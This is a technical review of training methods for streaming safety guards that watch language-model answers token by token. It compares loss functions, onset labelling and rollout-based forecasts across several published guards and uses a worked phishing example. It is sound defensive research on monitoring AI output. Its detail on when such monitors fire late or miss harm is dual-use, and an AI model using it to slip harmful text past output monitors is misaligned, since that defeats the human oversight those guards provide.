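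Averaging handles isolated errors differently. A single $+3$ among tokens at $-3$ raises the 16-token average only to about $-2.6$, or a probability of 0.07. The spike in the table would almost disappear, and the weighting would mostly act on longer runs of false alarms. But averaging also delays detection, so when harmful text at $+3$ follows an opening at $-3$, the average does not rise above zero until the ninth harmful token. In use, Cunningham and colleagues replace the window with an exponential moving average, in which older scores gradually fade, because it requires storing only one number between tokens.

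### Results for the weighted loss

Cunningham and colleagues tested the two modifications on about 7,000 attempts by human attackers to get information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of these attackers had contributed training data. They set each version's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations, then compared how many attacks succeeded. Each modification alone reduced successful attacks compared with the unmodified scoring layer, and the two together reduced them most. The combination also beat the cumulative maximum and the gradual version from 2025. A window of about 16 tokens worked best, and both shorter and much longer windows did worse.

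The comparison is fair because all versions had the same limit on false positives, so the better loss did separate attacks from ordinary conversations more cleanly. It is less informative about timing, because an attack counted as stopped whether the guard fired early or late in the exchange. The experiment also trained only a linear layer on top of an unchanged model. A guard that retrains a whole language model, like the one from 2025, can reshape its hidden states to fit the labels and might gain less from the new loss. The finished scoring layer still flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, so the choice of loss had not solved the problem of false alarms on advanced but harmless chemistry.

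### Fixing the two ends of an answer

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, also start from one verdict per answer, but they copy it only to the end. Their guard reads the hidden states of the model that writes the answer and carries a compact memory from token to token. The loss anchors both ends. The last ten tokens should match the verdict on the whole answer, and the first ten should be safe whatever the verdict. For the tokens in between there are no labels, only two penalties on how the score moves:

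$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ends}} + \lambda_{1}\,\overline{|p_t - p_{t-1}|} + \lambda_{2}\,\overline{\max(0,\; p_{t-1} - p_t)}$$

The bars stand for averages over the answer. The middle term penalises every change and the last term penalises falls. (The formula printed in the paper has the last difference the other way round and would penalise rises, but the accompanying text describes a penalty on falls.)

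In the ready-to-send phishing answer, the score has to start low and end high. A single climb from 0.1 to 0.9 has a total change of 0.8 wherever it happens, so the guard can place the climb where the text gives the clearest evidence without increasing the penalties. If the score climbs, drops by 0.3 and recovers, the total change is 1.4, and the fall adds a further penalty. In the warning-signs answer, the score is low at both ends, so any rise in the middle adds a penalty, and the fall that follows adds a larger one.

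The researchers tested the memory and the loss separately on answers that Qwen3-8B wrote to prompts from two safety datasets, WildGuard and S-Eval. They report F1 (maximum 1), which falls with both false alarms and misses. The "finished" F1 uses only the score at the last token, while the "streaming" F1 counts an answer as flagged if any token sets off the alarm.

| Version | WildGuard, finished | WildGuard, streaming | S-Eval, finished | S-Eval, streaming |
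|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple scoring layer | 0.241 | 0.498 | 0.702 | 0.784 |
| With memory | 0.843 | 0.509 | 0.897 | 0.901 |
| With the anchored loss | 0.667 | 0.412 | 0.885 | 0.853 |
| With both | 0.846 | 0.833 | 0.928 | 0.925 |

The version in the second row was trained only on the final verdict, and it illustrates the warning in *Run One, Get Two*. On WildGuard, it does well on finished answers but badly in a stream. Adding the anchored loss hardly changes the finished score but raises the streaming score from 0.509 to 0.833. On S-Eval the gain is only 0.024. Harmful answers make up 284 of the 1,725 test answers in WildGuard and 533 of the 1,000 in S-Eval, so false alarms on safe answers reduce F1 more on WildGuard. The larger gain on WildGuard therefore suggests that the anchored loss mainly removes false alarms.

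Without the memory, the loss made the streaming score on WildGuard worse. This may be because a simple layer that scores each hidden state on its own has no good way to keep its scores steady, but the paper does not investigate this or test the penalties one at a time. On S-Eval, results improved as the number of anchored tokens at each end rose from one to six, and declined when the number became too large.

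A comparison on FineHarm suggests how much the training method matters when the labels stay the same. Li, Wu and colleagues trained Kelp on this dataset, again with only one label per answer, using a base model of the same family and size as the largest classifier from Li, Sheng and colleagues. Although a single token was enough to set it off, Kelp wrongly flagged 3.6% of the safe answers and caught 99.1% of the harmful ones. The earlier classifier wrongly flagged 36.8% of the safe answers when applied to prefixes. A guard trained on FineHarm's token-level labels, which needs several harmful tokens in a row before it fires, wrongly flagged 2.3% and caught 97.2%. One label per answer is evidently enough for good results on this dataset, at least with a suitable loss and a memory. These figures measure only whether the guard fired, not whether it fired at the right moment.

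### Correcting the copied labels

In *ShieldHead*, Xuan, Mao and colleagues (2025) copy the answer's label to every token and then revise the token labels during training. They point out that an unsafe sentence contains many neutral words, such as "are" and "the", which the copied label also marks as unsafe.

The method keeps one prototype for each class, a running average of the hidden states that the guard most confidently places in that class. For each token, it compares the hidden state with the safe and unsafe prototypes to get a score $s$ between 0 and 1. The token's label $Y$ then moves towards that score:

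$$Y_{\text{new}} = \alpha\,Y_{\text{old}} + (1-\alpha)\,s$$

The labels stay fixed for the first 2,000 training steps while the prototypes form. After that, $\alpha$ falls from 0.98 to 0.5, so each update can change the labels more. For example, a token with a copied label of 1 may have a hidden state much closer to the safe prototype, with $s = 0.1$. An update lowers its label to only 0.98 when $\alpha$ is 0.98, but to 0.55 when $\alpha$ is 0.5. The slow start is necessary because the guard selects the tokens that form the prototypes, and its early selections are unreliable.

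Copied token labels helped only with the correction. On two sets of finished answers, a version of the guard trained only on verdicts for complete texts had an average F1 of 80.0 out of 100. Adding copied token labels without the correction lowered this to 79.7, and adding them with the correction raised it to 81.7. On prompts, the uncorrected labels lowered F1 slightly more, from 76.7 to 75.8. The differences are small, but both drops suggest that copying labels without the correction can be worse than using no token labels.

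These results concern finished text, and the evidence for ShieldHead as a streaming guard is weak. Xuan and colleagues had two people label every token in 30 prompt–response pairs, and the guard reached an F1 of 84.7 on them. But 1,745 of the 2,694 tokens were unsafe, so a guard that called every token unsafe would have scored about 78.6. When Li, Wu and colleagues ran ShieldHead on their own benchmark, its F1 on WildGuard was 58.5 for finished answers and 33.1 for streamed ones. They are proposing a rival method, so their version of ShieldHead may not be the best possible. Still, the low streaming score fits the design, because revising labels one token at a time does not prevent a single stray high score.

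Wei and colleagues revise the copied labels in a way that takes account of order. In the first pass through the data every token of a harmful answer has the target 1. Before each later pass, the method looks at where the guard's scores rose in the previous one and builds a profile that climbs from 0 to 1 in step with those rises. The new target mixes the profile with the original label:

$$q_t = \beta + (1-\beta)\,c_t$$

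Here $c_t$ is the share of the total rise that occurred by token $t$, and $\beta$ shrinks from one pass to the next. Suppose the score stayed flat through the opening, then rose by 0.5 and by 0.3. Then $c_t$ is 0 for the opening, 0.625 after the first rise and 1 after the second. With $\beta = 0.5$, the targets are 0.5, 0.81 and 1. Each pass lowers the target for the opening a little further, and no human has to mark the onset.

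The method's weakness is that it refines the targets using the guard's own scores. If the guard has learned to react to the prompt and its score jumps at the first token, the profile reaches 1 immediately and the refined targets are the same as the copied ones. The method can improve a guard that already responds to the harmful passage, but it cannot correct one that relies on the prompt. Lowering the first score would again require safe answers to dangerous prompts.

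### Whether risk can fall as an answer proceeds

Several of these methods assume that the score should not fall. The cumulative maximum cannot fall by definition, and both Kelp and ADTGuard penalise falls directly. Li, Wu and colleagues argue that a later return to "safe" would serve no purpose, because a streaming guard stops the answer once it becomes unsafe.

The assumption is almost true by definition if a label describes the text so far, because harmful instructions do not become harmless when a warning follows them. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* labels every token after the first unsafe one as unsafe, and the people who labelled tokens for ShieldHead followed the same rule.

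The assumption that the score should never fall is false for a forecast. In the earlier example, an opening has one harmful and nine safe continuations, so its best score is 0.1. When the next sentences show which way the answer is going, an accurate forecast rises to 1 in the harmful case and falls to 0 in the nine safe ones. If the score could never fall, the nine safe answers would stay at 0.1 even though the risk was gone. Averaged over all the answers that share an opening, an accurate forecast has to fall about as much as it rises. A penalty on falls therefore conflicts with the forecasting aim that Sharma and colleagues set for their classifier, and so, strictly speaking, does their own cumulative maximum. They accept this because the system cannot take back a stop.

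Even a guard that scores only the text so far may be right to lower its score as the answer continues. An answer about phishing might quote a deceptive message in full and then explain which details give it away. Until the explanation begins, the text looks the same as an answer that supplies a message ready to send. The guard's uncertainty is justified at that point and should shrink when the explanation arrives.

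In such a case, a penalty on falls in the score may teach the guard to wait before raising the score, as the builders want, or to keep it high after the explanation. Kelp's anchor at the end favours waiting in safe answers, because the last ten tokens have to be safe. ADTGuard's target of 0 for every token of a safe answer also favours waiting. The penalty does less harm in these systems than it would alone, provided that the training data contains safe answers with alarming passages in the middle.

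In Lenin and colleagues' first corpus, 33,431 answers, or 7.0%, partly refuse and partly comply. Such an answer might decline at first and then describe "how it is generally done". It is unsafe only from the procedure onwards, so the guard's forecast of harm should fall during the refusal and rise when the procedure starts. Copying the whole answer's verdict onto the opening refusal would teach the guard that the refusal is a sign of harm, unless the corpus contains enough complete refusals to outweigh it. In this corpus, complete refusals outnumber the mixed answers by nearly three to one.

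Li, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that not every answer goes from harmless to harmful, and describe their penalties as soft preferences. To check the anchor at the start, they had a language model find the first harmful word in each harmful answer. It was within the first ten tokens in only 1.25% of cases. This supports treating openings as safe, but does not address whether risk drops later in an answer. The result also reflects the ordinary chat models that wrote those answers, which tend to start with a preamble or a disclaimer. In Lenin and colleagues' first corpus, about 98% of the unsafe answers are harmful from the first token, so Kelp's anchor would mislabel the opening of nearly all of them.

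## Marking the point where harm begins

Instead of assuming that an answer's opening is harmless, builders can look for the onset in each unsafe training answer. They label the tokens before it safe and the tokens from it on unsafe. With an onset at token $o$, the label of token $t$ is

$$y_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the answer is safe, or } t < o \\ 1 & \text{if the answer is unsafe and } t \ge o \end{cases}$$

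Onset labels remove the conflict that copied labels create over the shared phishing paragraph. They mark the paragraph safe in both answers, so its best score is 0 however often it leads to harm. The guard learns to score the harm already in the text rather than predict whether harm will follow. The two kinds of label are identical for an answer that is harmful from its first word, so onset labels make a difference only if the training data contains unsafe answers with harmless openings.

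Even people find it difficult to mark where harm begins. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* mentions low agreement between human annotators on token-level labels. Developers mostly use language models to find the point, and they prompt them for quite different outputs.

### Harmful words in FineHarm

FineHarm, the dataset from Li, Sheng and colleagues, holds about 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers. Many of the answers come from the safety dataset WildGuard. To get more harmful ones, the researchers gave dangerous prompts to an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 and labeled each answer by a majority vote of three moderation tools. This gave them 14,064 harmful and 29,564 harmless answers, each with one label for the whole answer.

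Next, a language model split the answers into sentences and labelled each one harmful or harmless. The researchers kept a harmful answer only if it had at least one harmful sentence, and a harmless answer only if it had none. Finally, they used software to pick out the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the harmful sentences, and labelled only those words harmful. They reasoned that harmful intent shows in such words more than in words like "of" or "and".

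In FineHarm, words that come after the first harmful one can therefore still be labelled harmless. Suppose the phishing message contains the line "Confirm your password on the secure page". "Confirm", "password", "secure" and "page" get the harmful label, while "your", "on" and "the" get the harmless one. If a later sentence in the answer is harmless, all its words are labelled harmless. In harmful answers to harmful prompts, 46.0% of the sentences and 32.8% of the words carry the harmful label.

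To fit these labels, a guard has to raise its score at "password" and lower it again at "on", although the text has not become any safer. It can do this only by taking into account the kind of word it has just read. This partly supports the complaint in *NExT-Guard* that token-level labels teach guards to react to keywords, but the guard also needs the context, because "password" is labeled harmless in FineHarm's safe answers. Li and colleagues found that their largest guard stops answers mainly at verbs and nouns, which they take as a sign that it attends to harmful actions and their objects. But function words never carry the harmful label in training, so the finding may only mean that the guard learned the labeling rule.

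The researchers had tried two other ways of finding harmful words. In one, they ran each harmful answer through a safety-trained model and its uncensored counterpart, and marked the tokens whose probabilities differed greatly between the two. In the other, they prompted GPT-4o-mini to make the answer harmless by deleting words, and marked the deleted words. They rejected both methods after inspecting the results by hand. A guard with 1.5 billion parameters reached a macro F1 of 89.9 with labels from the probability method, 92.8 with labels from the deletions and 97.9 with labels based on parts of speech. These scores measure verdicts on whole answers, and a guard can get those right even if its training labels mark the wrong words.

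The rule about consistent sentences may have made the dataset easier than real traffic. It left only 16,245 of the 29,564 harmless answers, a loss of 45%, compared with 9% of the harmful ones. The researchers instructed the labelling model to mark sentences that were "harmful or sensitive", so the rule probably removed many harmless answers on sensitive subjects. The warning-signs answer could easily be among them, because it explains how phishing emails obtain passwords. Such boundary-harmless examples are the most important for training a guard, and they would be scarce in the test set too, because the researchers split the same filtered data into training and test sets.

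### Response and token labels together

Li and colleagues used FineHarm to train the Streaming Content Monitor, which has two scoring layers on top of a shared language model. One scores every token. The other reads the hidden state of the last token and judges the complete answer. The second layer exists only during training, where it is meant to give the shared model some sense of how unfinished answers are likely to end. The total loss is

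$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{logic}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance. The token and answer terms are ordinary cross-entropies against the two kinds of label. The logic term links the two layers, because a harmful answer ought to contain at least one harmful token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{logic}} = -\ln\left(1 - c + c\,m\right)$$

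Here $c$ is the score for the complete answer and $m$ is the highest token score. If the guard gives the answer a score of 0.9 and the highest token score is 0.2, the term is 1.27. If the highest token score rises to 0.95, the term falls to 0.05.

The researchers also want every token of a harmless answer to count as harmless, but this formula hardly enforces that. When the answer scores 0.1 and one token scores 0.9, the term is only 0.01. The term mostly raises token scores in answers that look harmful, so training on the token labels has to correct false alarms in harmless ones. Results with and without the logic term fit this reading at two of the three model sizes. For the 7-billion-parameter monitor, adding the term raised the share of harmful answers caught from 92.4% to 97.2%, and the false-positive rate from 0.7% to 2.3%. Both rates also rose for the smallest monitor. The middle-sized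 one caught more harmful answers with fewer false positives, which the formula alone does not explain.

In use, the monitor stops an answer once four tokens, not necessarily consecutive, have scored above a threshold. The table compares the monitor with guards of the same size that were trained only on finished answers and then used to judge prefixes.

| Size of the base model | Finished-answer guard: safe answers flagged | Finished-answer guard: harmful answers caught | Monitor: safe answers flagged | Monitor: harmful answers caught |
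|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.4% | 90.6% | 3.9% | 95.2% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.8% | 98.7% | 2.1% | 98.0% |
| 7 billion | 36.8% | 98.4% | 2.3% | 97.2% |

Macro F1 rose by 6.9, 10.1 and 18.9 points. At the two smaller sizes, the monitor came within 0.3 points of a guard that reads the whole finished answer, and at the largest size it scored 4.7 points higher.

Nearly all of this gain comes from fewer false alarms, but the comparison does not show that word-level harm labels caused it. The monitor was also trained on unfinished text, unlike the models it was compared with. Kelp did about as well on the same dataset with one label per answer, so most of the improvement may come from training the model to score every position, whichever sensible loss is used.

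The monitor stopped harmful answers after an average of 18% of their tokens. Li and colleagues measure this from the start of the answer, not from the first harmful word, so the figure does not show whether the monitor stopped soon after the harm began or before it.

### Sampled continuations and a judge

The Qwen Team uses two tests to find a single boundary in each answer. It starts with a complete answer already labeled unsafe or controversial. For every prefix of that answer, several language models generate multiple continuations, called rollouts. The full-answer version of Qwen3Guard then classifies each completed text, and the prefix passes the first test if at least 85% of these texts are classified as unsafe or controversial.

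A large language model then judges each prefix that has passed the first test. It is instructed to assess only the text in the prefix, without predicting what follows. The onset is the first token at which both tests are positive. That token and all later ones get the label of the original answer, so in a controversial answer they are labeled controversial. Earlier tokens are labeled safe.

The rollouts alone measure how likely harm is. The Qwen Team added the judge because a harmless token can have mostly unsafe continuations simply because the models writing them are prone to produce harmful text. In the ready-to-send phishing answer, to use invented figures, perhaps 40% of the rollouts from the shared paragraph contain a deceptive message, too few for the rollout test to mark the paragraph unsafe. When the answer then announces "Here is a message you can send", the share jumps to 95%.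 The text still doesn't contain a deceptive message, so a judge that follows its instructions should call it safe. Both tests mark the text unsafe only once enough of the message has appeared to be recognisable.

The combined label therefore marks harm already present in the text, at least if both models are accurate. Harmful text stays in the answer whatever comes after it, so almost every rollout from a harmful prefix should count as unsafe. The judge will usually determine the onset, with the rollouts as a check. The rollouts matter most if the judge flags harm too early, for example at a single suspicious phrase that most continuations show to be harmless. They also delay the onset when the harmful fragment is so slight that the full answer could still count as safe.

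This procedure takes a lot of compute. With ten rollouts per prefix (a hypothetical number), a 600-token answer requires 6,000 continuations and as many verdicts from the full-answer guard. That guard's mistakes also carry over into the labels. The Qwen Team chose the 85% threshold because the resulting labels agreed well with human annotations in pilot experiments, but it gives no figure for the agreement. Human token labels are also not very consistent, which limits how precise any such comparison could be.

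To check the trained guard, the team asked annotators to mark the first unsafe sentence rather than the first unsafe token, and discarded the answers on which the annotators disagreed. In nearly 86% of the 813 ordinary answers that remained, the guard's first alarm fell within the marked sentence. This is fairly good evidence that the labels are in roughly the right place, but only for answers where the harm begins clearly enough for people to agree on the sentence.

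### Whole sentences instead of tokens

*SentGuard* labels by sentence from the start, because tokens are fragmentary and a verdict on the whole answer comes too late. A sentence usually expresses a complete thought. A fragment such as "Ask the reader to confirm" could belong to a lesson or an instruction, and the rest of the sentence often shows which.

Sentences also suit the way SentGuard works. Most streaming guards produce a number from each hidden state, but SentGuard generates its judgement as text, including the kind of response, the level of risk and the categories of harm. Each judgement takes about 36 milliseconds. In the developers' test data, the average answer had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, so checking after each chunk takes 16 judgements instead of 160. The system shows only chunks that have passed, so where the harm begins within a chunk doesn't affect what the user sees.

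The training dataset, StreamSafe, contains 62,000 full and partial conversations. Some start from simulated harmful questions with both safe and unsafe answers, and others come from the public dataset Aegis 2.0. To make a partial conversation, the developers split an answer at its punctuation marks and keep the text up to a chosen point. They choose points throughout safe answers, but in unsafe answers they choose more points around the first unsafe sentence because the guard has to learn what changes there.

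Each full or partial conversation is labeled safe, uncertain or unsafe. When text is uncertain, a company can either keep watching or intervene. The uncertain label is useful near the point where harm begins, because the text there may not be clearly safe or unsafe. For example, "Here is a message you can send" could reasonably count as uncertain.

Training begins with full conversations only, from which the guard learns the format of its judgements and the categories of harm. It then continues with full and partial conversations together:

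$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{full}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{prefix}}, \qquad \lambda = 4$$

The prefix term has four times the weight of the full term. Keeping the full term presumably stops the guard from losing its ability to judge complete answers.

To measure what the prefixes add, the developers compared this guard with one trained on full conversations only. On WildGuardTest, the share of unsafe answers flagged within two sentences rose from 61.3% to 88.7%, and the first alarm came at sentence 2.6 on average instead of sentence 8.9. On StreamSafe's own test set, the same share rose from 66.9% to 89.8%.

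The improvement could still come from a shift of the threshold. *SentGuard* rules this out because the improvement persists at later sentences, but a guard that flags answers more readily would also catch more of them at every position. Settling the question would require the false-positive rates of both versions, which the comparison does not include. The finished guard flags 4.5% of the safe answers in WildGuardTest, but the version trained on full conversations may have flagged fewer.

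The evidence that sentence-level guards raise fewer false alarms than token-level ones is also mixed. SentGuard flagged fewer safe answers than the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream on BeaverTails and Safe-RLHF, but slightly more on XSTest and WildGuardTest. The two guards also differ in training data and base model, so even a consistent difference could have had other causes.

### A quoted passage and extra weight around it

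For their first corpus, Lenin and colleagues had a judge copy, word for word, the first passage that makes an answer unsafe. Software then searched the answer for this quotation and recorded the position of its first character. If there was no exact match, the software tried again after normalising the text, or looked for just the beginning of the quotation. Asking for a quotation makes sense because language models count characters unreliably, and the search also exposes passages the judge invented.

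If the recorded position falls inside a token, the whole token counts as unsafe. From there on, the guard's targets follow the rule at the start of this section, with some exceptions. The loss leaves out the prompt, any answer on which two judges disagreed, and the entire unsafe answer when its harmful passage lies beyond the 2,048-token limit and so never reaches the guard.

Leaving out contested answers prevents the guard from learning from labels that are little better than guesses. But Lenin and colleagues acknowledge that the line between analytical detail and a usable procedure is sometimes disputed, and the judges presumably disagree most on such answers. Leaving them out means the guard gets no training on some of the hardest cases it will meet. SentGuard's uncertain label keeps comparable cases in the data, though someone still has to decide what the system should do when the guard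 applies that label.

Most tokens in a long answer are far from the onset and comparatively easy to classify, so Lenin and colleagues give the tokens near it extra weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,\mathrm{CE}(y_t, p_t)}{\sum_t w_t}$$

The weight $w_t$ is $\lambda$ for the onset and the 16 tokens on either side of it, and 1 for every other token. The extra weight applies only to unsafe answers with some safe text before the onset. In the first phase of training, $\lambda$ is 5. Suppose the ready-to-send phishing answer is 180 tokens long and the deceptive message begins at token 61. The 33 tokens from 45 to 77 then have 53% of the answer's total weight, compared with 18% if all tokens counted equally. An alarm that comes slightly too early or too late therefore adds far more to the training loss than it would with equal weights.

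Locating the onset makes little difference in the first corpus, because nearly all the unsafe answers there are harmful from the first token and would get the same labels if the verdict were copied to every token. The second corpus contains 27,280 unsafe answers with a harmless opening, and its builders know each onset exactly because they generated the opening and the harmful continuation separately. Such answers make up about 23 times as large a share of the unsafe answers as in the first corpus, so the researchers lowered $\lambda$ to 3.

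The multilingual guard is trained on PolyGuardMix, a dataset in 17 languages that labels only whole responses. Outside English, its training data doesn't mark where harm begins, so every unsafe answer is treated as unsafe from the first token.

### The phishing answer under each scheme

Suppose that the 180-token phishing answer ends with 20 tokens offering to write a shorter version. The schemes would label it roughly as follows, if each labelling model made no mistakes:

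| Scheme | Shared opening (tokens 1–60) | Deceptive message (61–160) | Closing offer (161–180) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied verdict | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| FineHarm | Safe | Nouns, verbs and adjectives unsafe, other words safe | Safe |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | Safe | Unsafe once the deception is recognisable | Unsafe |
| SentGuard | Safe | Unsafe from the end of the first sentence that reveals the deception | Unsafe |
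| HaloGuard 2.0 | Safe | Unsafe from the first word | Unsafe |

The schemes differ at the start of the message. If it opens with "Dear customer", the harmful passage begins at "Dear", but nobody could recognise a deception from that word. HaloGuard 2.0 still labels it unsafe and gives it extra weight. To match that label, the guard has to infer from the question and the opening that a deceptive message is coming. The labels therefore require a little forecasting, even though HaloGuard 2.0's stated aim is to judge the text so far. Qwen3Guard-Stream's judge avoids this, but the user may see a few more words of the message before the text gives the guard grounds to flag it.

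### An onset ten tokens too early

Labelling models sometimes put the onset in the wrong place. A judge may begin its quotation with the sentence leading up to the harmful passage. A search for the quotation's opening words may find them earlier in the text. FineHarm's labelling model may mark a merely sensitive sentence as harmful.

Suppose the onset in the ready-to-send answer is marked at token 51 instead of 61. The ten mislabelled tokens are the end of the shared paragraph, perhaps "a reason to hurry and asks for a password" and the full stop. These words describe phishing without helping anyone carry it out. They are now labelled unsafe in the ready-to-send answer but still labelled safe in the warning-signs answer, so the guard again gets opposite labels for identical text.

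The extra weight makes this worse. The wrong onset is within 16 tokens, so the mislabelled tokens have weight $\lambda$ in the unsafe answer, but the same tokens have weight 1 in a safe answer. If $n$ safe answers share the opening, the loss at each of these tokens is proportional to

$$-\lambda \ln p - n \ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest at

$$p = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + n}.$$

With the correct onset, the best score would be 0. With the wrong one it depends on the weight and on the number of safe answers:

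| Safe answers with the same opening | Equal weights | $\lambda = 3$ | $\lambda = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.36 |

The released HaloGuard 2.0 stops an answer when two consecutive scores reach 0.70. With one safe answer and either of the weights that Lenin and colleagues use, a guard that had learned these scores would cut off the warning-signs answer before the end of the shared paragraph. The same labelling error would not trigger a stop with equal weights, or with three safe answers at any of these weights. Safe continuations therefore protect the guard against badly placed onsets as well as copied labels.

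Occasional mistakes matter much less than consistent ones. Imagine many such pairs of one unsafe and one safe answer, with the onset ten tokens early in a share $e$ of them. The unsafe answers with correct onsets now also mark the end of the paragraph safe, and they do so with the extra weight. The best score becomes

$$p = \frac{\lambda e}{\lambda + 1}.$$

With $\lambda = 5$, this is only 0.08 if one onset in ten is early, but 0.83 if all of them are. A judge that makes occasional errors therefore does little damage, but one that always starts its quotation a sentence too soon trains the guard to fire a sentence too soon. A judge could also be accurate on chemistry but consistently early on fraud, which an average over all subjects would hide.

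FineHarm may be prone to this kind of error. If its labelling model treats descriptions of phishing as sensitive, it marks them as harmful in harmful answers. It would mark the same descriptions in safe answers too, and those answers would then drop out of the dataset, even though they could have corrected the early labels that remain.

If the onset is instead marked ten tokens too late, the first ten tokens of the deceptive message count as safe, and the guard learns to let them pass. The user sees a little more harmful text, but the warning-signs answer is unaffected because it does not contain those tokens. A short buffer can make up for this delay, but it cannot restore a safe answer that the guard has cut off. When a labelling model is unsure between two places, the later one is usually the better choice, except on subjects where even a few tokens of harmful text could be dangerous.

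Lenin and colleagues do not report how moving the onsets affects their guard. Anyone with their training data could test this by shifting every onset ten tokens in each direction, retraining the guard and comparing when it fires. The same experiment should vary the weight near the onset, since a high weight helps only if the labels there are accurate. The loss does not exclude any tokens around the onset, so the tokens whose labels are most likely to be wrong influence the guard's training most.

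## Labelling a beginning by where it is likely to lead

Onset labels teach a guard to score the shared phishing paragraph near 0 and raise the score only when the deceptive message begins. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) argue that a guard should act sooner. Their guard, StreamGuard, scores a prefix by the harm likely to follow it. In their example, an answer begins "To build a bomb, first you must". These words contain no instructions, so a guard trained on onset labels may classify them as safe. StreamGuard should score them high if the likely continuations are harmful.

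Anthropic's 2025 classifier also predicts whether an answer will become harmful, but it learns from labels copied from the whole answer to each prefix. These labels mark even common openings such as "I", "The" and "This" as unsafe whenever the answer turns out to be harmful. Kavumba and colleagues instead sample several endings for the same prefix.

### Estimating risk from sampled endings

For a prompt $x$ and the first $t$ tokens of an answer, $y_{\le t}$, the target is the expected harmfulness of the completed answer:

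$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,J(x,\; y_{\le t} + \text{continuation})\,\big]$$

Here $J$ is a judge's score between 0 (harmless) and 1 (harmful), and the expectation covers all the continuations that a language model might write, weighted by their probability. Nobody can compute this exactly, so the builders sample $K$ rollouts and average their scores:

$$\hat v_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J_k$$

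If the judge finds a usable deceptive message in two of eight rollouts from the phishing paragraph, the paragraph's target is 0.25.

Once harm has appeared, a label based on where the text is likely to lead is nearly the same as an onset label. The two differ on the text before the onset, so the dispute is about how to label that text.

The estimate is noisy. If the judge gives yes-or-no scores and the true risk is $v$, the standard error is

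$$\sqrt{\frac{v(1-v)}{K}}$$

With $v = 0.25$ and $K = 8$, the standard error is about 0.15. One in ten such prefixes will have no harmful rollouts and get a target of 0, while about one in nine will have at least four and get a target of 0.5 or more. Sixteen rollouts reduce the standard error to 0.11, and halving the standard error always takes four times as many rollouts. Graded scores vary less than yes-or-no scores with the same average, so 0.15 is the largest standard error for this risk with eight rollouts.

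Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, measured this noise while building a guard that forecasts from an answer's first few tokens. They compared small samples with 128 rollouts from the same ten-token beginnings. With eight rollouts, the root-mean-square error was 0.10, and 5.6% of the beginnings switched between safe and unsafe. With sixteen, the error was 0.07, and 3.6% switched. These errors fit the formula well if $v(1-v)$ averages about 0.09, its value at a risk of 0.1. Most beginnings are presumably less ambiguous than one with a risk of 0.25.

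Random errors partly cancel in training, as they do with misplaced onsets. Errors from the judge or the choice of rollout model do not cancel, and sampling more rollouts does not remove them.

### How StreamGuard learns to forecast

The prompts and answers come from the training splits of four public safety datasets: WildGuard, Aegis 2.0, ToxicChat and BeaverTails. Four language models (Llama 3 8B and 70B, and Qwen2.5 7B and 72B) each write four continuations of a prefix, sixteen rollouts in all. The judge is the full-answer version of Qwen3Guard 8B, in a strict mode that counts controversial text as unsafe. Kavumba and colleagues sample rollouts only for unsafe prompts, because only those have unsafe answers in their data.

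In long answers, prefixes are labelled densely near the start and more sparsely later. Far fewer labels would probably have been enough. A version with targets at the first token and every eighth token after it reached the same average F1 on final verdicts, 81.9, and flagged almost the same share of safe answers. For a 600-token answer, that schedule takes about 1,200 rollouts, compared with 9,600 for a target at every token.

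The loss is the usual cross-entropy with a fractional target:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \Big[\hat v_t \ln p_t + (1-\hat v_t)\ln(1-p_t)\Big]$$

$\mathcal{T}$ is the set of labelled positions in the answer. At the last token, the dataset's own verdict replaces $\hat v_t$.

Each term is lowest when $p_t$ equals $\hat v_t$. Suppose that four of the sixteen rollouts from the phishing paragraph are harmful. If each rollout is scored yes or no, the loss at that prefix is the same as if the paragraph appeared in sixteen training answers with copied labels, four harmful and twelve safe. Safe rollouts therefore replace the existing safe answers with the same opening that the builders would otherwise have to find, which removes much of the unfairness of copied labels.

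The substitution is incomplete, though, because the guard receives only the average, not the text of the twelve safe endings. It can learn that the opening is usually harmless, but these rollouts don't train it to score the warning signs that might follow.

Kavumba and colleagues also stress that their targets transfer between model families. A label such as "unsafe from token 61" can't be used with a model that splits text into tokens differently. A forecast applies to the text itself, so the researchers could reuse targets computed with Llama 3's tokenizer to train guards built on Gemma 3 and Qwen3. This is convenient but hardly a reason to prefer forecasting, since Lenin and colleagues store each onset as a character position, which also works with any tokenizer.

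### StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream compared

The F1 column below gives the average score on six public benchmarks of safe and unsafe answers. The next three columns come from the 813 unsafe answers in which the Qwen Team's annotators marked the first unsafe sentence. An alarm is on time if it comes by the end of that sentence. The last column covers the safe answers in XSTest-Response, a set of replies to questions that sound dangerous but mostly are not. Qwen3Guard-Stream runs in strict mode throughout.

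| Guard | Average F1 | On time | Late | Missed | Safe answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8B | 80.4 | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard, Llama 3 8B | 81.9 | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 4B | 81.0 | 91.0% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 4.9% |
| StreamGuard, Llama 3 3B | 81.0 | 92.4% | 2.8% | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 0.6B | 78.8 | 88.3% | 2.1% | 9.6% | 7.1% |
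| StreamGuard, Llama 3 1B | 80.2 | 92.9% | 1.6% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
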